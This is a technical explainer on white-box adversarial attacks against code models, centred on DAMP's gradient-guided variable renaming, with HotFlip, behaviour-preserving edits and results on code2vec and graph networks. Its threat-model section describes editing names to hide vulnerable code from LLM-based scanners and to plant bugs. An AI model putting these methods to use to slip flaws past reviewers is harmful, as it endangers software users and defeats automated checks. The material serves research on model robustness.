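# White-box adversarial attacks on code models and training against them

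## Code models, gradients and edits that keep a program's behaviour

A code model is a neural network that takes source code as input and predicts a label, a ranking or further text. Programmers use such models to search code, look for security flaws and write new functions. An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a trained model predict wrongly, although the right answer has not changed. For code, the alteration is most often a new name for a variable. In *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code*, Yefet, Alon and Yahav (2019) gave a model a short Java method that sorts an array, and the model correctly predicted the name "sort" with a probability of 98.54 per cent. When they renamed the variable `array` to `ttypes` and changed nothing else, the method still sorted the array, but the model predicted "contains" with a probability of 99.97 per cent.

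They calculated `ttypes` from the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its answers, rather than finding it by trial and error. The calculation showed which name would push the model towards the answer they wanted. An attack that uses a model's weights and gradients in this way is called a white-box attack.

### What code models do

Five tasks come up again and again in the research:

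- In method-name prediction, the model receives the body of a function and proposes a name, which serves as a very short summary.
- In finding a misused variable (the VarMisuse task), the model picks the variable that belongs in a blank slot. If the programmer wrote a different one, there may be a bug.
- In vulnerability detection, the model labels a function as vulnerable or harmless.
- In code search, the model ranks stored pieces of code by how well they fit a query in ordinary language.
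- In code generation, the model continues a program or writes one from a description.

*Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (Asgari, de Koning and colleagues, 2025) reviews 45 studies of how code models cope with altered programs and sorts the models into three families. Small networks such as code2vec learn a single task directly from code. Pretrained models such as CodeBERT first learn from a large body of code and then get further training for a specific task. General-purpose large language models learn from all kinds of text and can take on a new task from instructions alone.

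### Tokens, loss and gradients

A network computes with numbers, so code must first be converted into numbers. Software splits the code into tokens, which are keywords, operators, whole names or, in many newer models, fragments of names. A model's vocabulary is the list of tokens it has entries for. Each token in the vocabulary has a one-hot vector, which is as long as the vocabulary and has a 1 at that token's position and 0 everywhere else. If the vocabulary were `count`, `index`, `name` and `result`, the one-hot vector for `index` would be (0, 1, 0, 0). Multiplying this vector by a table of learned numbers selects the token's row in the table. This row is called the token's embedding, and the rest of the model computes with embeddings.

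Training needs a measure of how wrong an answer is. This is the loss, written J(θ, x, y), where θ stands for the weights, x for the input and y for the right answer. For a model that spreads probability over possible answers, the usual loss is minus the logarithm of the probability on the right one. It is about 0.01 when that probability is 0.99, and about 4.6 when it is 0.01. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each number that somebody could adjust, and each slope tells how fast the loss would rise if that number went up slightly. Training moves every weight a little way against its slope, many times over:

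$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla_\theta J(\theta_t, x, y)$$

Here η is the step size, for example 0.001. Training changes the weights while the program x stays fixed. An attacker instead keeps the weights fixed and changes the input, using the gradient of the loss with respect to that input.

### The fast gradient sign method, and why code needs something else

The simplest attack of this kind comes from image recognition. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, called it the fast gradient sign method:

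$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y))$$

The attacker computes the slope of the loss for every pixel, keeps only its sign, and shifts the pixel by a small fixed amount ε in the direction that makes the right answer less likely. In the best-known example, ε was 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest difference that an ordinary 8-bit image can record. The picture still looked like the same panda to a human, but the network labelled it a gibbon.

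Such tiny changes can have a large effect because they add up. Suppose part of a network multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and sums the results. If the attacker shifts every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by ε·m·n, where m is the average absolute weight. With n = 150,000, m = 0.01 and ε = 0.007, the sum grows by 10.5. Random noise of the same size would mostly cancel out. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that real networks are linear enough for this to hold, at least roughly.

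An attacker who wants one particular wrong answer t can use a second version of the formula. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) replaces y with t and the plus with a minus, so the step lowers the loss for t instead of raising the loss for y.

Attacks that make small changes to pixels do not carry over directly to programs. A pixel's brightness can go from 200 to 201, but no name lies one per cent of the way from `array` to `ttypes`. Slightly changing a one-hot vector produces something like (0.01, 0.98, 0.01, 0), which is not the vector of any name. A reader can also see any change to a name, unlike a small change to a pixel. Attacks on code therefore usually count a change as "small" if the program still does the same thing, often with a cap on the number of edits. Attackers also need a way to get from a gradient to an actual name. DAMP, the attack of Yefet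 and colleagues, does this by taking the gradient with respect to the one-hot vector.

### When a renaming is safe

A semantics-preserving transformation is an edit that leaves what the program does unchanged. Turning a `for` loop into an equivalent `while` loop is one, and so is adding code that never runs. Asgari and colleagues counted 121 different transformations in the literature. Renaming identifiers, meaning the names of variables, functions and the like, was the commonest kind by some distance, with 86.5 per cent of the studies using it. Here is a five-line Python function:

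```python
def total(prices):
    result = 0
    for p in prices:
        result += p
    return result
```

After a renaming of `result` to `index` it reads:

```python
def total(prices):
    index = 0
    for p in prices:
        index += p
    return index
```

Both versions behave the same when run. For example, both return 9 for the prices 2, 3 and 4. A human reader may find the new one slightly odd.

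Had the attacker picked `p` as the new name, the function would still run, but each pass through the loop would overwrite the running total, and the result for the same prices would be 8. The principle behind a safe renaming is what programming-language researchers call name-binding preservation. As *Language-Parametric Reference Synthesis (Extended)* (2025) puts it, every reference must lead to the same declaration as before. In practice that comes down to several conditions:

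- The edit changes every occurrence of the name within its scope (the stretch of program where the name stands for this variable) and leaves alone any occurrence that stands for something else.
- The new name is a legal one and not a keyword such as `for`.
- Nothing else in the same scope already has the new name.
- No use of the variable falls under another declaration of the new name further in. Programmers call this accident capture.
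- Nothing outside the edited text depends on the old name.

*Renaming Global Variables in C Mechanically Proved Correct* (Cohen, 2016) gives an example of capture. A C program has a global variable `x` and a function with a parameter `y` that returns `y + x`. If `x` is renamed to `y`, the function returns `y + y`, because both uses now refer to the parameter. If the function never used `x`, the parameter would still shadow the renamed global variable, or hide it inside the function, but the program would behave as before. Shadowing is therefore dangerous only when it captures a use. Forbidding it altogether rules out some harmless renamings, but it is safe and makes a tool simpler to write.

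The condition about outside code is the hardest to check, because a library may use the variable, or a caller in another file may pass an argument by name, as in `total(prices=[2, 3])`. Some programs also use reflection, looking up a name as text while they run, which an ordinary search for references will not find. Cohen proved by machine that a renaming tool for C preserves behaviour, but the proof has to assume that neither linked libraries nor embedded assembly code use the old or the new name. Local variables avoid most of these problems, so Yefet and colleagues renamed only those.

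Tools meant to preserve a program's behaviour change it more often than one might expect. Schäfer, Ekman and de Moor (2008), in *Sound and extensible renaming for java*, complained that the renaming commands in programmers' editors made too few checks, so that names ended up bound to the wrong declarations. Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025), in *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, applied 39 published transformations that were supposed to preserve behaviour to C and C++ functions and inspected up to 20 results of each by hand. Of the 39, 23 changed what the code did. One variable-renaming tool, for example, did not account for assembly code inside a C function. Many of the 39 are more intricate than renaming, and some came from tools built for other kinds of input, so the figure does not estimate how many published attacks are invalid, but it does show that each transformation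 labelled "semantics-preserving" needs checking.

Sun, Oprea and Wong (2026), in *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors*, used a compiler to check their edits. Of 1,434 functions that compiled before a renaming, 131 no longer compiled after it, because the new name collided with one from the standard headers, such as `size_t` or `printf`. They counted these cases as failed attacks. Edited code can compile and still behave differently, as the `p` version of the function above shows, and they do not claim to have proved identical behaviour.

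### Who might attack, and what they need

Hiding a flaw from a scanner is the motive that best fits current practice. Many software teams run automatic checks on each change before merging it, and a language model may now be one of those checks. Sun and colleagues imagine somebody whose vulnerable code the scanner has flagged, and who edits names, comments or dead code until the scanner passes it, without fixing the flaw.

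*Vulnerable Code Search* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who plants a file in an open-source repository for strangers to find and copy. The attacker chooses names that make the file rank high for one particular query. The search service computes its embeddings in advance and later compares only those, so a file that looks harmless when the service indexes it may never be examined again.

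Third, an attacker could slip in a bug. Yefet and colleagues renamed a local variable in one C# method from `destination` to `scsqbhj`, and a model filling a blank in a different method then chose the field `SourceType` instead of the correct `DestinationType`. The two fields have the same type, so the faulty program compiles. The bug enters the program only if a person or tool accepts the model's choice. *Generating Adversarial Computer Programs Using Optimized Obfuscations* (Srikant, Liu and colleagues, 2021) adds the case of a developer who disguises open-source code to pass it off as a company's own.

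What an attacker can do depends on their access to the model. With white-box access, they have the weights and can compute gradients, as is normally the case when the developer has published the model. With black-box access, they can only submit inputs and look at the outputs. They can still try one name after another and keep what works, which is roughly the method of *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* (2026). In an intermediate case, the attacker computes the edit on an open surrogate model and then tries it on a closed one. Yefet and colleagues call an attack white-box even if the attacker only has a model similar to the target, whereas Sun and colleagues call this black-box. Even with the weights, an attack may be impractical because of the computation it requires. Sun and colleagues needed about 20 hours on one high-end graphics processor to optimise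 a single kind of edit for a model with 32 billion parameters.

A targeted attack must make the model give one chosen wrong answer, while a non-targeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer. The distinction disappears for a vulnerability scanner with two labels, since "harmless" is the only wrong answer for a vulnerable function. When a model chooses among many thousands of method names, making it predict a chosen wrong name is much harder than making it predict any wrong name.

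### How researchers count success

Researchers define attack success rate differently. Yefet and colleagues count programs, and an attack on a program succeeds only if it changes the prediction as intended. Srikant and colleagues count output tokens, because their model generates a function's name word by word. Suppose a model correctly predicts the two-word names of ten functions, and an attack then makes it get one word wrong in each of five names. The success rate is 50% by program and 25% by token.

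Most researchers also leave out inputs that the model gets wrong without any attack. This is sensible, but it can greatly raise the model's score before the attack. Srikant and colleagues tested only functions whose names the model had predicted perfectly, so their F1 score (a measure of overlap between the predicted and the true words) starts at 100. They compared their attack with an earlier one by Ramakrishnan and colleagues, who had scored the same type of model on its whole test set, where its F1 was 34.3 before any attack.

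An attack with a high success rate can also do modest damage if the model detected little to begin with. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, the scanner built on Llama 3.1 8B detected only 31 per cent of 5,000 vulnerable functions before the attack, and at least one of five kinds of edit defeated 99.7 per cent of those detections. CodeAstra, a purpose-built model, detected 69 per cent and lost 95 per cent of its detections. Llama did worse by success rate, but CodeAstra's detection rate fell more than twice as far, by about 66 percentage points against 31. These figures count a detection as lost if any of the five kinds of edit worked, so an attacker limited to one kind will succeed less often.

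Code search doesn't assign labels that an attack could change, so Wang and colleagues measure how much closer a piece of code moves to the query and how far the correct results fall in the ranking. These measures can't be converted into the share of programs on which an attack fools the model. Asgari and colleagues ask researchers to standardise the names of their measures and give the exact formula for each. Until researchers do this, the comparisons worth trusting are mostly those that one team made on the same model, with the same programs and the same limit on edits.

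## How DAMP finds an adversarial variable name

DAMP, short for Discrete Adversarial Manipulation of Programs, starts from a program that the model gets right. The attacker picks one local variable, and the algorithm searches for a new name that makes the model's answer wrong. Trying every name would also work, but slowly. In a version of the attack code that Yefet and colleagues have since replaced, the search covers 100,000 names, so trying them all would mean running the model 100,000 times for a single variable. DAMP ranks the whole list with one gradient computation and then runs the model on a few names from the top. For a model with a fixed list of names, it goes like this:

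1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the variable's one-hot vector.
2. Rank all the names in the vocabulary by that gradient.
3. Throw out any name that another variable in the program already has.
4. Rename the variable to a top-ranked name wherever it occurs, and run the model on the result.
5. Stop if the answer is now wrong in the intended way. If not, return to step 1 with the new name in place, up to a fixed number of rounds.

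### Why the row number has no useful slope

In practice, models rarely build one-hot vectors. The software stores each name as a whole number, say 4,217 for `array`, and the model fetches row 4,217 of its embedding table. This is fast, but it gives an attacker no useful slope to follow. As a function of the row number, the lookup's output stays constant between whole numbers and jumps at them, so the slope is zero almost everywhere. Even a nonzero slope would not help much, because the order of the rows is arbitrary and row 4,218 may hold a name unrelated to `array`.

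Multiplying a one-hot vector by the table fetches the same row, and this operation does have a slope. Write E for the embedding table, with one row per name, and v for the variable's one-hot vector. The embedding is then

$$e = E^{\top} v$$

An entry of v can rise from 0 to 0.01, which mixes one per cent of another name's embedding into e. No program contains such a mixture, but the network can compute a loss for it, so the loss has a slope in that direction. Yefet and colleagues replace the lookup with the multiplication because this makes the loss differentiable with respect to v without changing the network's outputs.

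Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding e. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to v is E·g. Its entry for each name is the dot product of that name's embedding with g, so a single matrix multiplication scores every name in the vocabulary. In the attack code an embedding has 128 numbers, so scoring 100,000 names takes about 12.8 million multiplications, which is little work for a modern processor.

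A variable usually occurs more than once, and a renaming has to change all its occurrences together. The same v then feeds into the network at several positions p, and the gradients from those positions add up:

$$\nabla_v J = E\,G, \qquad G = \sum_p g_p$$

The positions don't always match the name's occurrences in the source code. The code2vec network breaks a method into paths through its syntax tree (a diagram of how the parts of the program nest), with a name or other token at each end of a path. One occurrence of `array` can be at the end of many paths, and each path contributes to G.

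### Towards one wrong answer, or away from the right one

For a targeted attack, the update moves v against the slope of the loss for the chosen wrong answer t:

$$u = v - \eta\,\nabla_v J(\theta, x, t)$$

For a non-targeted attack, the loss is the ordinary one for the right answer y, and the update goes uphill:

$$u = v + \eta\,\nabla_v J(\theta, x, y)$$

The result u has an entry for every name, and DAMP picks the name with the largest entry (the argmax). This turns u back into a one-hot vector, which represents a name that can be used in a program.

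If the model has only two possible answers, the two updates rank the variable names identically. But code2vec chooses among roughly 200,000 method names, so the rankings can be very different. A variable name that makes "sort" less likely may spread the probability over hundreds of other answers without making "contains" any more likely.

### What the ranking estimates

Suppose the attacker replaces the old name with a new one at every position. Each embedding changes by the same amount, e_new − e_old. For a smooth function, the first term of a Taylor expansion estimates the effect of a change as the change times the slope. Here that means

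$$\Delta J \approx (e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}})\cdot G$$

Wang and colleagues derive the same formula for code search, but they replace the loss with the similarity between code and query, so they look for the largest increase in similarity. Because their models split names into fragments, they sum the gradients only over positions where a fragment belongs to the identifier in question. They leave out the same fragment where it is a keyword by itself or part of another identifier.

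In a small invented example, embeddings have two numbers instead of 128, the vocabulary has four names, and the variable `array` occurs twice. The gradients of the targeted loss at the two occurrences are (0.6, −0.4) and (0.2, −0.8), so their sum is G = (0.8, −1.2).

| Name | Embedding | Entry in the one-hot gradient | Estimated change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| `array` | (1, 0) | 0.8 | 0 |
| `items` | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.4 | −0.4 |
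| `ttypes` | (−0.5, 1) | −1.6 | −2.4 |
| `temp` | (0, −1) | 1.2 | +0.4 |

For `ttypes`, the embedding changes by (−1.5, 1), so the estimated change in the loss is −1.5 × 0.8 + 1 × (−1.2) = −2.4. The attacker wants the loss for the chosen wrong answer to fall, so DAMP tries `ttypes` first and `items` second. The estimate for `temp` is a slight increase in the loss.

Each number in the last column is the entry for the new name minus 0.8, the entry for `array`. The 0.8 is the same in every row, so leaving it out would not change the order of the names. The subtraction matters only when the attacker compares replacements for different variables, which have different old names.

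### Why a small step changes nothing

Taken literally, the update formulas change the variable's name only if η is large enough. With η = 0.001, a typical step size for training, the targeted update leaves `array` with an entry of 0.9992 and gives `ttypes` only 0.0016, so the argmax returns `array` and the program doesn't change. A new name's entry exceeds the old one's only if η times the estimated fall in the loss is greater than 1. For `ttypes`, the estimated fall is 2.4, so η must be greater than 1/2.4, or about 0.42.

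With η = 1, the entries for `array`, `items`, `ttypes` and `temp` are 0.2, −0.4, 1.6 and −1.2, so DAMP picks `ttypes`, which has the largest entry. Yefet and colleagues call u a distribution over names, but these numbers include negatives and do not add up to 1, so they are better read as scores. The introduction to their paper instead describes taking the argmax over the gradient itself, which leaves out the 1 that the old name's entry starts with. The new names rank in the same order either way, regardless of η.

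The step size also doesn't determine how far the embedding moves. Once DAMP has picked `ttypes`, the embedding changes from (1, 0) to (−0.5, 1), whether η was 0.5 or 50. In an attack on an image, a small ε keeps the change small enough for the slope to predict its effect fairly well, but an attacker replacing a variable name can't limit the change this way.

### Testing a name and searching further

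Before testing a name, DAMP checks for collisions. The sorting method from the original paper already has a variable called `temp`, so renaming `array` to `temp` would produce the line `int temp = temp[j]`, which is not valid Java. Yefet and colleagues say the check looks for existing variables with the same name. It is unclear whether this includes fields of the surrounding class. It should, because if a local variable is renamed to `size`, code that used a field called `size` can end up referring to the local variable instead.

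The attack then runs the model on the renamed program to check whether the new name works. This forward pass is an ordinary prediction and needs no gradients. The check is necessary because a lower loss does not guarantee success. If the loss for "contains" falls from 5 to 2.6, its probability rises from 0.7 to 7.4 per cent, and the model may well still predict "sort".

When a single replacement fails, DAMP runs a breadth-first search, which tests all candidates from one round before starting the next. The search width is the number of top-ranked names to try from each starting point, and the depth is the number of rounds. With both set to 2, as in the experiments on code2vec, the search first tests the two top-ranked replacements for `array`. If neither works, it puts each of them into the program in turn, computes a new gradient and tests the two top-ranked replacements for that name. The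 search therefore needs at most 2 + 4 = 6 candidates and three gradient computations.

Recomputing the gradients matters because those at `ttypes` can differ from those at `array`. For the gated graph neural network (GGNN), a model that represents a program as a graph of connected parts, Yefet and colleagues used width 1 and depth 3, a single chain of three replacements. On a related network, GNN-FiLM, the attack needed a depth of 10 to work nearly as well as it did on the other models. Even so, a search took a few seconds at most.

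Each new name replaces the previous one, so the final program differs from the original in one variable name, however many rounds the search runs. In a later web summary, Yefet and colleagues write that DAMP first finds the most influential variable and typically renames two to four variables. In the paper, however, they describe and test changes to one variable at a time.

### When the estimate misleads

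*Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021), a survey of attacks that change words or characters, notes that this kind of estimate assumes that the loss is nearly linear around the current input and that the rest of the input stays fixed while one part changes. According to the survey, probably neither assumption holds in most cases, but the search usually finds an adversarial example anyway.

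The straight-line estimate can fail badly. In the invented example, if the loss for the wanted answer is 2 before the attack, the estimate for `ttypes` puts it at −0.4 afterwards. That is impossible, because a loss below zero would mean a probability above 1. The real curve has to flatten out somewhere. It may also turn upwards, and then `ttypes` could make the wanted answer less likely than `items` would. The other assumption can fail because a renaming changes all occurrences together. G adds up their separate effects, but the network may combine two occurrences in a way that neither slope captures.

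Because DAMP tests each candidate on the real model, a bad estimate can't produce a false success. It can still waste a forward pass or, worse, rank a good name too low to be tested. A longer shortlist reduces the second risk. *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems* (2020), which attacks translation software with the same kind of gradient, calls the estimate "imperfect" and tests the 50 best replacements at each position before choosing one. DAMP's width of 2 is small by comparison, and Yefet and colleagues acknowledge that a larger width or depth would find more adversarial names.

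Another remedy is to take the slope from a smoother version of the loss. Srikant and colleagues, whose attack also chooses where to edit, found that the loss for programs changes jaggedly even over short distances. They averaged the loss over ten randomly shifted copies of the relaxed one-hot vectors, which may hold fractions. With one editing site, this raised the share of output tokens that their alternating optimiser made wrong from 23.16 to 30.25 per cent. A second optimiser, which adjusted sites and names together, improved only from 23.32 to 23.95 per cent. Smoothing can evidently help considerably, but jaggedness alone doesn't explain why attacks fail.

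### The same idea in HotFlip

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) used one-hot gradients to choose replacements before DAMP did, changing single characters in news articles. In one example, changing "mood" to "mooP" switched a classifier's label for an article about Soweto from World, with 57 per cent confidence, to Sci/Tech, with 95 per cent confidence.

HotFlip represents a change from character a to character b as a vector with −1 in a's place, 1 in b's place and 0 everywhere else. The slope of the loss along that vector is

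$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(a)}}$$

The last column of the table shows the same difference for names. HotFlip does need the old character's term, because it compares changes at every position in the text. Unlike HotFlip, DAMP sums over all the places where a variable occurs.

HotFlip uses a beam search to make several changes in a row. After each step it keeps the b most promising edited texts and computes new gradients for each, which takes on the order of b·r model runs for r changes. Testing every possible change at every step would take b·r·L·|V| runs, where L is the length of the text and |V| the size of the alphabet. In a hypothetical case with b = 10, r = 20, 200 characters of text and an alphabet of 70, the beam search takes about 200 runs and exhaustive testing 2.8 million. With a beam of 10, Ebrahimi and colleagues fooled their classifier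 on more than 90 per cent of articles, even when they counted only wrong answers given with at least 90 per cent confidence.

The method did far worse on whole words. Replacing "good" with "bad" in a film review changes its meaning, so a different prediction would be correct. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore allowed only replacements with a similar embedding and the same part of speech, and did not replace very common words such as "the". Under these rules they found 41 adversarial examples with one or two changed words, 2 per cent of the reviews the model had classified correctly. Renaming a variable does not change what the program does, so the attacker can use nearly the whole vocabulary. This freedom probably helps attacks on code more than any refinement of the gradient does.

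Yefet and colleagues present the targeted attack as their main advance over HotFlip and other attacks on text. That claim is fair about what earlier researchers had tried, but HotFlip can also be made targeted by using the loss for a chosen wrong answer and reversing the sign. Srikant and colleagues describe DAMP as a first-order method similar to HotFlip, which seems right for the update step.

### Taking the nearest name instead

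An attacker could also shift the embedding itself instead of the one-hot vector. The shifted point will rarely be the embedding of a real name, so the attacker picks the name whose embedding is closest. *TextBugger* (2018), a study of attacks on text classifiers, included this approach as a baseline. The baseline shifts the embeddings with the fast gradient sign method and then rebuilds a text from their nearest neighbours.

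In the invented example, G is (0.8, −1.2), so a targeted step moves the embedding of `array` left and up by equal amounts. A step of 0.2 moves it from (1, 0) to (0.8, 0.2), which is the embedding of `items`. The attacker therefore picks `items`, with an estimated change of −0.4, and misses `ttypes`, which has an estimated change of −2.4. A step of 0.05 leaves `array` as the nearest name, so the name doesn't change. A step of 1 reaches (0, 1), where `ttypes` is closest. The result depends heavily on the step size, and a name near the shifted point may not lie in a useful direction from the original point.

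DAMP avoids this by scoring the names directly. Yefet and colleagues argue that the one-hot gradient gives the best discrete value for following the slope, while the nearest neighbour carries no such guarantee. Their claim holds only for the straight-line estimate of the loss. That estimate is more reliable close to the starting point, which favours the nearest neighbour. DAMP often picks a distant name because a longer move along the same slope gives a larger estimated change in the loss. The risk is acceptable because checking a name takes only one forward pass.

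### An extra variable that nobody uses

If a method has no suitable variable to rename, DAMP can declare a new one at the end of the method, give it a random name and then rename it as it would any other variable. In the sorting example, adding `int upperhexdigits;` made code2vec predict "escape" with 100 per cent probability. Yefet and colleagues call this variant DeadCode, and their preliminary tests suggested that the declaration works about as well elsewhere in the method.

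This variant leaves the original lines unchanged, so a reviewer may be less likely to notice the edit. But the new name occurs only once, which gives the attack fewer places to influence the model's prediction than a variable used throughout a method. Yefet and colleagues suggest this is why the variant generally fooled code2vec less often than renaming did.

A defender could delete unused variables before showing the code to the model. Yefet and colleagues reply with the well-known result that no program can recognise unreachable code in every case. That result helps an attacker who hides dead code behind a complicated condition, but it does little for one who adds a bare declaration like `int upperhexdigits;`, which many compilers and editors already flag.

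### Names built from characters

The two graph networks compute a variable name's embedding from its characters instead of using a fixed list of names. They do this with a convolution, a small calculation that slides along the name and combines neighbouring letters. DAMP therefore takes the gradient with respect to a one-hot vector for each character, so the new name can be any string. Yefet and colleagues got names such as `scsqbhj` and `bzodhi` this way, whereas the names for code2vec, such as `ttypes`, all come from its training data.

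The change makes the search space much larger. Seven lower-case letters can form about 8 billion names, too many to score one by one, but the gradient has only 7 × 26 = 182 entries, one for each letter in each position. The estimate is cruder, though, because each entry rates one letter with the others held fixed. The convolution combines letters, so several changes that look good separately may not produce a good name together.

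Both networks perform the VarMisuse task, where an attacker could cheat by renaming the correct variable or the wrong one that the attack is trying to make the model pick. To prevent this, Yefet and colleagues renamed only a third variable.

### Edits without a gradient, and searches that fail

Swapping two independent statements can also leave a program's behaviour unchanged, but DAMP cannot choose such a swap. It uses the gradient to compare possible entries for an existing slot, and statement order is not such an entry. Two statements also cannot be partly swapped, so there is no slope to compute. Yefet and colleagues conclude that swaps are not differentiable and so do not allow targeted attacks.

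The conclusion goes a little too far. Without using a gradient, an attacker can try every legal swap in a short method, run the model each time and keep one that gives the wanted answer. A gradient estimate is also possible for models that read code as a sequence of tokens. HotFlip treats inserting a character as a series of replacements, because every later character in the word moves by one place, and an attacker could describe a swap in the same way. But the estimate would then have to cover many large changes at once, where a linear approximation is least reliable. Swapping also takes more care than renaming, because a tool must first check that neither statement depends on the other.

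Even for renaming, DAMP can fail. Repeated downhill steps are guaranteed to reach the lowest point only if the loss is convex (bowl-shaped), and a neural network's loss generally isn't. There may also be no name for this variable that makes the model answer "contains". If DAMP reaches its maximum depth without finding one, it stops and counts the attack as failed.

A failed search therefore doesn't prove that the program is safe from renaming. For one variable in code2vec, a tester could settle the question by running the model on every name in its vocabulary, which the attack code caps at about 1.3 million names. When names are built from characters, the number of possibilities soon becomes too large to test them all.

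## DAMP's results on code2vec and graph neural networks

Yefet and colleagues tested DAMP on three neural networks and presented the results at a programming-languages conference in November 2020. One network, code2vec, dates from 2018 and predicts the names of Java methods. The other two, GGNN and GNN-FiLM, come from software released in 2019 and fill in missing variables in C# programs. Programmers now mostly use much larger language models, so these results are for an earlier generation of code models.

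### How the three networks use names

Alon, Zilberstein and colleagues (2018), in *code2vec*, describe how the network turns a method's syntax-tree paths into a prediction. For each path, it looks up three embeddings, one for the path and one for the token at each end, and joins them into a vector c. A learned layer compresses this to c̃ = tanh(Wc). The network then takes a weighted average over all the paths:

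$$v=\sum_i \alpha_i\,\tilde c_i,\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{\exp(\tilde c_i\cdot a)}{\sum_j \exp(\tilde c_j\cdot a)}$$

The vector a is learned in training, and the weights α add up to 1. Finally, the network compares v with a learned vector for each method name it can predict and picks the best match.

A variable's name therefore affects the prediction by changing both the content of every path that ends in it and the weight those paths get. A name that increases the weight of its own paths reduces the weight of all the others.

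Alon and colleagues knew that code2vec depends heavily on names. When they hid the tokens at the ends of the paths from the trained network, its F1 score fell from 58.4 to 12.3. When they hid the paths and kept the tokens, it fell only to 40.6. The hidden tokens included types and constants, so variable names do not account for the whole drop, but they did warn that uninformative or adversarial names usually make predictions less accurate. In *Demystifying What Code Summarization Models Learned*, Wang and Wang (2023) looked for the smallest part of a method that still gave the same prediction. For code2vec it averaged about 14 tokens, roughly a fifth of the method, which makes it less surprising that one new name can change the prediction.

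GGNN works on a graph of the program. In *Learning to Represent Programs with Graphs*, Allamanis, Brockschmidt and Khademi (2017) gave each token and each part of the syntax tree a node, and drew edges for relations such as "next token" or "where the program last wrote to this variable". Each node starts with a vector based on its label. In every round, it adds up the messages from its neighbours and uses the sum to update its vector. The GGNN that Yefet and colleagues attacked runs six rounds, so a name can influence nodes up to six edges away. The network then compares the blank with each candidate variable and picks one.

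Brockschmidt (2019), in *GNN-FiLM*, changed how the network computes these messages. In GGNN, the message from node u to node v is W·h_u, where h_u is the vector of the sending node and W depends on the type of edge. In GNN-FiLM it is

$$\gamma_v \odot (W h_u) + \beta_v$$

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The network computes γ and β from the vector of the receiving node, which can therefore turn parts of a message up or down. GNN-FiLM runs ten rounds. On unaltered programs the two networks were close, with 87.0 per cent accuracy for GNN-FiLM and 85.7 per cent for GGNN on projects that had also supplied training data.

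### Programs, targets and baselines

The Java data set has more than 16 million methods from about 9,500 popular projects, 300 of which are reserved for testing. Yefet and colleagues left out methods with no local variable or parameter to rename. The C# data set has about 220,000 examples from 29 projects, and each example has two to five variables of a suitable type for the blank.

They attacked only programs that the network already predicted correctly. For method names, this probably excludes most of the test set. In *On the Generalizability of Neural Program Models*, Rabin, Bui and colleagues (2020) trained code2vec and two other networks on similar Java data and found 2.8 times as many wrong predictions as right ones. The wrong predictions also changed more often when the code was edited without altering its behavior, so the restriction removes the less stable cases.

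The results below are robustness figures, the percentage of these programs on which the attack fails. The targets for code2vec were ten method names drawn at random from those that occur at least 10,000 times in the training data. For the graph networks, the target was a randomly chosen wrong candidate.

Each baseline had as many tries as DAMP:

- RandomVar tries random names from code2vec's vocabulary and serves only for non-targeted attacks.
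- CopyTarget renames the variable to the wanted method name, and then tries names with similar embeddings.
- TFIDF uses word statistics from the training data. If a variable name occurs 50 times, 40 of them in methods called `run`, its score for `run` is 0.8, and the attacker tries the names with the highest scores.
- CharBruteForce replaces the letters of a name at random, and serves for the graph networks.

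TFIDF needs the training data but not the network's weights, so it shows what an attacker could do without gradients.

### Results on code2vec

When the non-targeted attack renamed one variable, code2vec's robustness was 6.0 per cent with DAMP, 34.1 per cent with random names and 53.5 per cent with TFIDF. When the attack added an unused variable instead, the figures were 21.8, 54.9 and 84.0 per cent, respectively.

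The gradient clearly helps, but random names already fool code2vec about two times out of three. Much of the random names' success comes from having several tries. Rabin and colleagues found that a single renaming to a neutral name like `var0` made about 17 per cent of code2vec's correct predictions wrong on their largest data set. Six independent tries at that rate would succeed 68 per cent of the time, although tries on the same method are not independent.

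Targeted attacks were much harder, and the results varied widely between targets:

| Wanted prediction | CopyTarget, renaming | TFIDF, renaming | DAMP, renaming | DAMP, unused variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `mergeFrom` | 72.8 | 9.0 | 10.4 | 22.7 |
| `init` | 84.5 | 74.3 | 48.4 | 87.6 |
| `run` | 95.1 | 40.9 | 51.5 | 77.6 |
| `load` | 86.8 | 85.5 | 55.7 | 86.7 |
| `remove` | 84.9 | 84.8 | 63.2 | 80.0 |
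| `add` | 92.9 | 86.7 | 68.6 | 93.8 |
| `value` | 99.8 | 71.8 | 76.8 | 98.3 |
| `size` | 99.5 | 77.9 | 78.3 | 96.0 |
| `isEmpty` | 88.6 | 98.1 | 79.0 | 87.6 |
| `clear` | 89.6 | 89.0 | 82.8 | 97.9 |

*Robustness in per cent. Lower numbers mean a more effective attack.*

The abstract of the DAMP paper reports a success rate of "up to 89%" for targeted attacks. This is the rate for `mergeFrom`, by far the easiest of the ten targets. The success rate of DAMP's renaming averages about 39% across all ten targets and is only 17% for `clear`.

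TFIDF beat DAMP's renaming on four targets: `mergeFrom`, `run`, `value` and `size`. The difference was small except for `run`, where TFIDF succeeded on 59 per cent of programs and DAMP on 48 per cent. Some variable names evidently occur so often in methods called `run` that counting them works better than following the gradient of the loss. TFIDF succeeded only 28 per cent of the time on average and hardly worked for `isEmpty`, but an attacker with the training data could try both methods.

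The variable `array` occurs nine times in the sorting method that code2vec mislabelled as "contains", so renaming it to `ttypes` changes every path that ends at one of those occurrences. The loops, the comparison and the swap are unchanged, and a programmer would still recognise a bubble sort.

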